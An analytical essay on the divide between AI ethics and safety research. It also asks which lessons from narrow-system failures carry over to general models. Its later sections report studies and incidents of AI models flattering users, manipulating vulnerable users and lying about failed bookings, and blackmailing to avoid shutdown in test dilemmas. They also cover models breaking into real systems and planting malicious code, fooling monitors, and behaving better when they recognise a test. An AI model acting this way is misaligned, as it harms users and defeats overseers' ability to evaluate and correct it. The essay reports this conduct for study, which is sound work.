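On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate all the jobs, and develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Russell, Tallinn, Soares and Omohundro signed it. So did Acemoglu, less than two years after telling people to stop worrying. Tom Gruber, who led the team that designed Siri, and Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest, also signed. Both had helped build well-known narrow systems.

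The letter's first note lists twelve works in support of its claim that AI poses profound risks. They include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report and Russell's *Human Compatible*. Some of the others are about present harms or near-term effects, but none of the twelve is mainly a study of a particular narrow system in use, such as an accident investigation or an audit of a recommender system.

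The letter also cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that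 Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the letter's publisher.

By this time the two sides were arguing about the same kind of system. *Stochastic Parrots* is about language models, and so, in effect, was the letter. In 2016 "harm today" had mostly meant harm from narrow AI, so a dispute about present and future harm was more or less a dispute about narrow and general systems. After ChatGPT, present harm no longer mostly meant harm from narrow AI, but the communities stayed as they were. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel over the letter as a sign of a budding "identity-based conflict".

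The statement by the four also attacked the worldview behind the letter. It called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organization, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and linked it to hopes of colonizing space and creating trillions of digital people. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this criticism in a 2024 paper, which gave the name TESCREAL to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that they believe drive the pursuit of AGI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites their paper for the argument that the focus on future threats obscures harm that AI systems already cause. The 2026 paper also calls it an oversimplification to suppose that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist.

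Ideology explains less about citations than it might seem. Someone who cares mainly about trillions of future people may well consider a wrongful arrest or a lost job small by comparison, but that gives them no reason to reject those harms as evidence. A longtermist who thought the pneumonia program showed how advanced AI might go wrong would have an especially strong motive to cite it.

### Attempts at reconciliation

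People had been trying for years to reconcile the two sides. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and thought that their shared interest in AI was a better starting point than their dispute. *Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, a legal concept in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, people worried about biased hiring and people worried about an AI takeover could both support independent audits.

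In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They thought people focused on the near term could learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term. They also thought people focused on the long term should pay attention to the present, because current choices about policies, research directions and collaborations could affect long-term outcomes.

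That is a good reason to care about driverless cars and benefits software, but it concerns gaining influence, not whether their failures might show how a more capable system would fail. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the pause letter also cites, came closer to connecting the harms themselves. It argued, two years before Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulating harms, that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. This makes present AI an indirect contributor to a catastrophe rather than evidence about how future systems would behave. Alexander's remark about parole algorithms came closer than most of the peace proposals to treating narrow systems as evidence.

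### Measuring the divide

Two recent studies tried to measure how separate the communities are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Each paper then got a score:

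score = safety keywords matched / (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety) and counted anything between as mixed. They found that 45% of papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and 9% mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and studied co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

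Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. They also report that safety researchers do 73.5% of their collaborating with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers 68.2% with others in ethics. These numbers fit together exactly if there are only two groups. For every 100 links between safety researchers there must then be about 36 links across the divide and 77 between ethics researchers, and

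(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

But 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, by Roytburg and Miller's own count. Two pure authors from opposite sides could not have written a paper together, because the paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. So the study presumably assigned mixed authors to whichever side they were nearer, although it describes them as working exclusively on one.

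Some of the 83.1% also comes from the method itself, because a joint paper counts toward the score of everyone who wrote it. Co-authors will therefore tend to get similar scores whatever their reasons for working together. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each person's record is the same paper. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but this also removes the overlap between co-authors, so the test can't measure how much the overlap contributed to the result.

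They also found that contact between the communities depends on a few well-connected people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many chains pass through the authors with the most links.

| Shortest chains that pass through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
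| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Shuffling the labels barely changes the result. Most chains would run through a few prolific people however the authors were divided, so this reflects academic co-authorship more than ethics and safety. A better sign of a real but modest gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps, against an expected 21.5%.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured whether papers discuss the other field at all, which is closer to citation. They sorted papers by origin instead of by keywords. Their 1,775 ethics papers are everything from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, and their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The safety set therefore includes work that never went to a conference, which Roytburg and Miller left out. A language model, GPT-6 Luna,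 gave each paper two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 3 and 4 as high and 1 and 2 as low gives four types of paper.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither engages with it nor combines concerns | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Engages with it, mainly to reject its framing | 1.5% | 0.3% |
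| Combines concerns without discussing its positions | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Engages with it and combines concerns | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, but attacks are rare on both sides. Only 32 of more than 3,500 papers are hostile, far fewer than newspapers and social media would suggest.

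Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the largest group "disengaged" and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from having no occasion to raise the subject. A paper on how image classifiers handle noise, for example, has little reason to mention either camp. The ratings are also less reliable than their precision implies. When the researchers rated 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures are not an independent check.

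Their map of shared problems is more useful for explaining what people cite. Both fields study opaque systems, bad benchmarks, misuse, and conditions that no longer resemble the training data. When conditions change, safety researchers usually ask whether the system still performs well, while ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair. The fields overlap most on whose values a system should follow, and hardly at all on robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. None of the 59 papers that both engage and combine concerns deals with robustness, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Yet many accidents with narrow systems would be most relevant to robustness, including one involving a car whose software did not account for people crossing roads away from crosswalks.

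Neither study counts how often papers on advanced AI risk cite failures of narrow systems. Roytburg and Miller note that people can influence each other without coauthoring. Both studies also largely miss the books, blogs and forum posts where much of the argument took place.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harm

The complaint that Crawford and Calo made in 2016 became much more common in 2023, though hardly anyone on either side offered data. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that even the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

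*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American. Some participants read five news headlines and short summaries about AI destroying humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various harms. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A dash means the article reports no result for that measure.

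| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the two results in the first row and the 0.18 below them are significant. The fall of 0.42, the only hint of distraction, is just short of significance and didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

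This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". But a rating scale lets people call every risk serious, whereas a legislator with time for one bill, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose. The researchers also asked some participants to rank risks, which would have forced a choice, but the article concentrates on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines in one afternoon is also not much like being exposed to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulation.

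Evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether talk of extinction drew attention and money away from the harms of deployed AI. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although concern about extinction had been in the news since spring. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with topics related to existential risk. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so annual support almost quadrupled. No one knows what such groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction, and ChatGPT had made every kind of worry about AI more prominent.

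Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, use the same point against one version of the distraction argument, in which talk of extinction distracts people from present harm by increasing hype and investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more concern about extinction. They grant that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harm, but question whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent.

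People who want stricter rules for AI may have a practical reason to talk about harms people can already see. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

### Scope rules

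An official document can leave out narrow systems because of its scope, even if nobody judged them uninformative. The International AI Safety Report, whose January 2025 edition Roytburg and Miller cite, covers general-purpose AI. A driverless car that kills a pedestrian therefore falls outside it, even if other developers could learn from the crash. Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports focus on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. But Raji, Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu are all among the report's authors, so a shortage of people who knew about present harms can't explain the neglect.

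The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems mainly by what people use them for, so software for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness would face heavy obligations. This is a sensible way to regulate hiring software, but it was an awkward fit for a general-purpose model that can both screen applicants and write code. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

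The pause letter applied only to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the pause would not affect systems already on the market. A recommender system could therefore fall outside the pause no matter how much harm it did. This limit made the demand narrow enough to be practical, but it also confirmed critics' impression that the letter's supporters had no interest in the harm AI was already doing.

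### Why people left narrow cases out

The split between the communities is only one possible explanation. People may also have left narrow cases out because of definitions, funding or careers, because companies keep their data private, or because they had considered the cases and judged them uninformative.

Arguments against generalizing from narrow systems certainly played a part. Bostrom had argued that good behavior in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave, and Alexander had his own reasons for keeping the subjects apart. But such reasoning doesn't fully explain the omission, because Bostrom's argument gives no reason to disregard real failures, and many writers left out failures as well as records of good behavior. Amodei and colleagues wanted a practical account of accidents but still used an invented cleaning robot as their example, and Raji and Dobbe had to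 look for real cases afterwards.

Definitions explain how the habit lasted. Once a report covers only general-purpose AI, or an essay says that narrow systems aren't especially scary, later writers can leave narrow systems out without repeating the argument. But definitions can't have started the habit, because people had to choose them and did so partly for Bostrom's reasons.

Closed data make it hard to show that a recommender changes what its users want, which probably explains much of why that claim remained plausible but unproven for so long. But they don't explain the neglect of the Tempe crash, which the NTSB described to the tenth of a second in a public report.

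The influence of money and careers is the hardest to assess. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave it out of their analysis, though they say that funding and other outside interests may be the main cause of open hostility between the fields. A young researcher whose grant comes from a donor worried about extinction would have little to gain from writing about benefits software, and Hoang's report of contempt for short-term work among effective altruists suggests that some people felt this pressure. But people also choose donors who already agree with them, so a correlation between funding and citations wouldn't prove that funding affected what was cited.

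The separation of the communities seems to me the wrong thing to blame on one side.

Ethics researchers knew the cases involving deployed AI best, but most of them saw no reason to use a hospital's mistake as evidence about superintelligence. Safety researchers had a use for such evidence but seldom read the work that contained it. Both groups had access to the 2015 pneumonia study. Crawford and Calo cited it to persuade funders to pay for research on hospitals, and only someone who belonged to both communities would have seen that it was also about what happens when people act on a machine's advice.

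## Which lessons from narrow systems hold for general models

The separation between the two communities would have mattered little if the failures of narrow systems had no bearing on general ones. By 2026 general models had failed often enough to allow a comparison. People who study narrow systems often conclude that training for approval corrupts the result, that users rely too heavily on automation, that systems fail outside the conditions they learned in, and that a long safe record justifies trust. The evidence from general models supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

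### Training for approval

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of truth or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, two days later, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

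OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

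A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the training score for an answer is

score = A + w × B

where A is the main signal, B is the approval users give and w is the weight on approval. A candid answer has A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, and a flattering one has A = 0.6 and B = 0.9. The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. If w starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.2, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together raise w to 0.6 and the flattering answer wins. The real changes were more varied than this, but the same thing can happen whenever a company tests changes one at a time and releases them together.

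OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction over the testers'. It later said this "was the wrong call". The episode is a clear example of Drexler's 2019 worry that companies would keep whichever adviser people liked best.

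Critics of recommenders often want companies to ask people what they think, because clicks partly record impulse. ChatGPT did ask users, through its thumbs-up button, but their ratings probably still rewarded flattery. The episode therefore supports the critics' account of the problem but is evidence against one of the solutions they favor.

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had published experiments on this kind of training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by a second language model that also rated its replies. The researchers trained the first model to produce more of what got the best ratings and less of what got the worst, then repeated the cycle with the new version.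 They used about 128,000 different openings, in four kinds of conversation:

- Therapy: a user wants encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or violence.
- Booking: the model tries to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this.
- Advice: a user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time.
- Politics: a user asks a question that gives away their own opinion.

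Within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became much more harmful after the same training.

In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. So Williams and colleagues made only a fraction of the therapy users vulnerable. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to identify those users and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

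It is easy to see why training would favor this. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point of approval from a vulnerable user and loses one from anybody else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone the harmful answer changes average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training eliminates it. Giving it only to the vulnerable users changes the average by +0.02, so training keeps it. The model need not identify them perfectly either. If it spots a share t of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags a share f of the others, targeting still pays when

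0.02 × t > 0.98 × f

So a model that identifies every vulnerable user can misjudge about one ordinary user in 49 without ending up worse off. The simulated users' character descriptions made the vulnerable ones fairly easy to identify, though Williams and colleagues found the same effect when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. A chatbot that remembers months of a real person's conversations would have much more information to judge from.

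Models that had learned to mislead users often scored about as well as before on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. The benchmark questions aren't tied to any particular user, so they lack the cues that trigger the behavior, and a tester could ask thousands of them without seeing it. Rarity alone doesn't explain the result, because a tester who read 200 random therapy conversations would expect to find about four with vulnerable users.

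Williams and colleagues tried remedies that helped only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to improve the therapy model's behavior but raised its benchmark scores, so it looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

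No real person took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues admit that their advice conversations were unrealistic. The GPT-4o update did reach real users, but it affected people broadly and obviously, which is partly why OpenAI noticed within days. Nobody has shown that a company's chatbot targets vulnerable users the way the small Llama model did. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy before each release. These should catch another failure like April's, but tests of this kind missed the targeted behavior in the experiments.

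Williams and colleagues came close to predicting the GPT-4o failure from recommenders. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had worked with Russell on the simulation of recommenders that shift people's tastes, and the 2024 paper cites that work as a demonstration of the same incentive. Williams and colleagues also pointed out that recommender companies already train on user feedback, and they expected similar commercial pressures to shape the training of language models. But other researchers had found sycophancy in language models in 2022 and 2023 without reasoning from recommenders, and OpenAI says that its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. People could therefore reach the prediction either from recommenders or by looking at language models themselves.

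The prediction was also wrong about the role of long horizons. Carroll and Russell's simulation had made long-horizon training look like the main danger, but Williams and colleagues produced severe harm with conversations of only one or two exchanges. When they extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, harm did not increase significantly, though they attribute this to unstable training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. So GPT-4o's failure is more like that of a recommender that mismeasures what people want than that of one that learns to change them.

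OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is sensible if users come to regret flattery, but in the recommender simulation, training on long-run engagement changed simulated users' tastes more than short-sighted training did. If an assistant influences what its users want, training it for their long-term satisfaction could bring back the problem Russell had warned about.

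The lesson about approval still holds for general models, probably with more force than for recommenders, because a recommender can only choose among existing items, whereas a language model can write a new message for each person. But researchers can work on failures they can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists sycophancy among the failures that public benchmarks can already detect. Failures are harder to address when the benchmark, like approval, is a poor proxy for good behavior.

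### Relying on the machine

Joshua Brown and the Uber operator in Tempe both stopped watching the road because their cars usually drove well, and either of them would have seen the danger by looking up. But someone reading a language model's answer may pay full attention and still be unable to tell that it is wrong. In the booking conversations, for example, the model generates a confirmation that it has bought the ticket, and the user can't see that the tool failed, however carefully they read the message.

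Training can make this worse. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, which found that training on human ratings can lead a model to convince people that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Unlike the booking experiment, that study used real people. A calculation with invented figures shows how this affects the value of a human check, assuming that people approve every correct answer and some of the wrong ones.

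| Model | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers that people approve | Approval rate | Approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 82% | 15% |
| Trained, and now more accurate | 90% | 40% | 94% | 4% |
| Trained, and now more convincing | 70% | 80% | 94% | 26% |

A company that tracks only approval would see the same improvement in the last two rows. For users, though, approval became a better sign of a correct answer in one row and a much worse sign in the other. The training that leads people to trust a language model may also make them worse at judging when not to trust it. By contrast, a driver who stops watching the road doesn't make the car's errors harder to see.

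A general model's breadth also makes its reliability harder to judge from experience. A driver who has used a lane-keeping system for 200 hours has seen it do the same task it will do tomorrow. Someone who has asked a chatbot 200 questions may have learned mostly from the ones they could check, such as recipes or facts about their own town. Suppose the model is wrong 1% of the time on those and 10% of the time on legal questions, which the user can't check. The user will have seen about two errors and will reasonably expect the same error rate on legal questions, about one wrong answer in a hundred, when the true figure is ten.

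OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode describes a change of this kind. The company wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. People were trusting ChatGPT with a new kind of task before the company had tests for it. Bad advice about a marriage also leaves no physical evidence for an agency like the NTSB to examine, so a company may learn about such errors slowly or not at all.

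Developers partly get around human inattention by using AI models as monitors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Such a monitor doesn't become less attentive after 50,000 uneventful trips, but it can have other weaknesses. The models that Williams and colleagues trained almost always justified harmful advice in their reasoning by appealing to the user's well-being, and a monitor that accepted this justification would let the advice through.

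The reasoning text may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI found more generally that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. People who trust a monitor because it used to catch problems could therefore be in the same position as Uber's managers, who assumed that having cameras on their operators was enough.

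This lesson probably holds for general models, but for a different reason. Complacency explains a good deal about cars, while the bigger problem with general models seems to be that their answers are hard to check and that experience on easy tasks misleads people about hard ones. Studies of raters and simulated users can't establish how often people at work act on a wrong answer they would otherwise have caught. Measuring that requires controlled experiments in which some people do the same job without the model.

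### Unfamiliar conditions

Narrow systems often fail in situations unlike their training data. In two such cases the software lost its competence, with Uber's unable to predict where a jaywalker was going and Cruise's unable to predict where an articulated bus ended.

As far as competence goes, this lesson holds much less well for general models. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, as an alignment researcher. Given one kind of misbehavior to correct, it searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained another model for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the result against safety benchmarks. It then adjusted the method to improve the scores. The researchers gave the same benchmarks to 28 experienced people, each with up to eight hours, and the best of the automated methods beat theirs. A route planner can only plan routes, so its history gave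 no reason to expect that an AI system could do this kind of research.

General models raise the question of whether good conduct carries over to new situations as well as competence does, which hardly arises for a route planner. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional ethical dilemmas. Earlier research had placed models from several companies in such dilemmas and found that they sometimes did terrible things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In experiments on older Claude models, training on similar dilemmas with good responses improved scores on the dilemma test but not on separate audits of the model's behavior.

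Another kind of training carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehavior fell to about zero on a test in which it was threatened with shutdown, a situation quite unlike giving advice. It also helped to train models on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Perhaps a model that learns the reasons for good behavior can apply them in more situations than one that learns only examples of the right answer.

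A result from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) supports the same conclusion. Before the usual alignment training, they gave models synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. So examples of good behavior don't fully determine what a model learns from them.

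If being honest and pleasing the user lead to the same answer in all 1,000 training cases, a model that has learned to do either will get a perfect score. If the two aims conflict in 5% of real conversations, the model that learned to please will go wrong in those, but its perfect score won't show this. The program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk had a similar weakness that didn't show up in its accuracy on the hospital's records.

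Lindsey wrote that December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This claim is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since some methods can work well while most do not. Lindsey's claim also comes from the company that makes Claude, which gains nothing commercially by making it.

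Chen and colleagues report more encouraging results. Across ten kinds of failure, their best methods still worked on a benchmark that the automated researcher had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of these checks tested for the same failure the method had targeted. A treatment for deception that still works under a different measure of deception is valuable, but a developer can't infer from it how the model will behave in a kind of situation that no benchmark covers.

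Some failures have happened outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to other organizations. All four happened during hacking tests from the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live.

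A system-safety engineer would recognize this as a case of a controller with an inaccurate model of the process it was controlling. Uber's software had the same problem with its missing pedestrians, and in Claude's case people had supplied the inaccuracy. But while Uber's car failed because it could not work out what was in front of it, Claude did its assigned task well enough to get into real systems.

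In the summer of 2026, during a test at UK AISI, another model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked people who had nothing to do with the test by trying to plant malicious code in software they would use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the episode. The model often reasoned, with bad arguments, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it would say, if asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

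That last finding bears on the dispute between Davis and Bostrom. Davis had seen no technical difficulty in getting a system that understands morality to follow it, but this system can say what would be harmful and often does it anyway. The finding doesn't prove that the difficulty is deep, since better training might remove it. But a spam filter could not have provided evidence on this question, because it has no understanding of harm for its behavior to contradict.

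The lesson that narrow systems fail in unfamiliar conditions applies only partly to general models. General models cope with unfamiliar tasks far better than narrow systems do, so it was wrong to infer from driverless cars that language models would be helpless outside their training data. In unfamiliar conditions, however, their good behavior is less dependable than their ability. A driverless car that can't handle a situation may stop in the middle of a junction, which is dangerous but easy to notice. A general model may carry out the wrong action smoothly, which makes the failure harder to detect.

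### What a good record is worth

The case for trusting a driverless car from its record is essentially statistical. If a car has probability p of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a fleet has p fatal crashes per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without one falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a fatal crash, one can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Companies can drive that far, and less serious crashes are much more common, so they provide useful evidence sooner. Kapoor and his co-authors wrote in 2026 that driverless cars are safer than human-driven ones.

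The calculation relies on some assumptions that cars satisfy fairly well. A mile is a natural unit of exposure to danger. Future miles resemble past ones, as long as the company doesn't expand to a snowy city without testing there. The car also drives the same way whether or not anyone is recording its crashes.

General models have no obvious equivalent of a mile driven, so their incident rates are hard to interpret. When Anthropic looked for more incidents like the four break-ins, it searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other work. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is about one incident per 120 million records, which sounds extremely safe.

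But most of those records gave Claude no chance to break into anything. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three of the incidents. That is one in 47,000, a rate more than 2,500 times higher. Even this figure includes runs in which the live connection made no difference. An operator would want to know how often a model attacks a real system when it is able to and believes it is in a simulation. Nobody has published the number of runs that meet those conditions. The earlier search also missed a set of records with internet access, including the fourth incident, so the first count of failures was too low.

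General models also change often. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it withdrew the sycophantic version, and it concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. Car companies update their software too, but a new version still does the same job on the same roads. An update to a general model can change how it responds to people across thousands of tasks, and its record before the update gives little indication of which tasks are affected.

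The most serious problem is that a general model may notice that it is being tested. UK AISI tested an Anthropic model before release and found that, in nearly every case, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American models within months. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced evaluation results.

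How much it influences them is harder to say. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum user peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had only lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and one added line, which peralice chose as the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier post. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 7% rate would have underestimated the rate without the line by a factor of about five.

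An evaluator usually doesn't know how often the model has recognized a test. Let a be the share of tests it recognizes, and suppose that it cheats in 7% of those. If it cheats in 10% of all the tests, its rate when it doesn't suspect a test is

(10% − a × 7%) / (1 − a)

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Cheating when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 85% | 27% |
| 90% | 37% |
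| 95% | 67% |

As recognition becomes common, the same test result becomes compatible with almost anything, and a small mistake about *a* matters a great deal. More miles always help when testing cars, but more testing of the same kind doesn't help here, because it measures the 10% more precisely and leaves *a* as uncertain as before.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models recognize tests, using tools that read their internal activity. According to cheema's summary of the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

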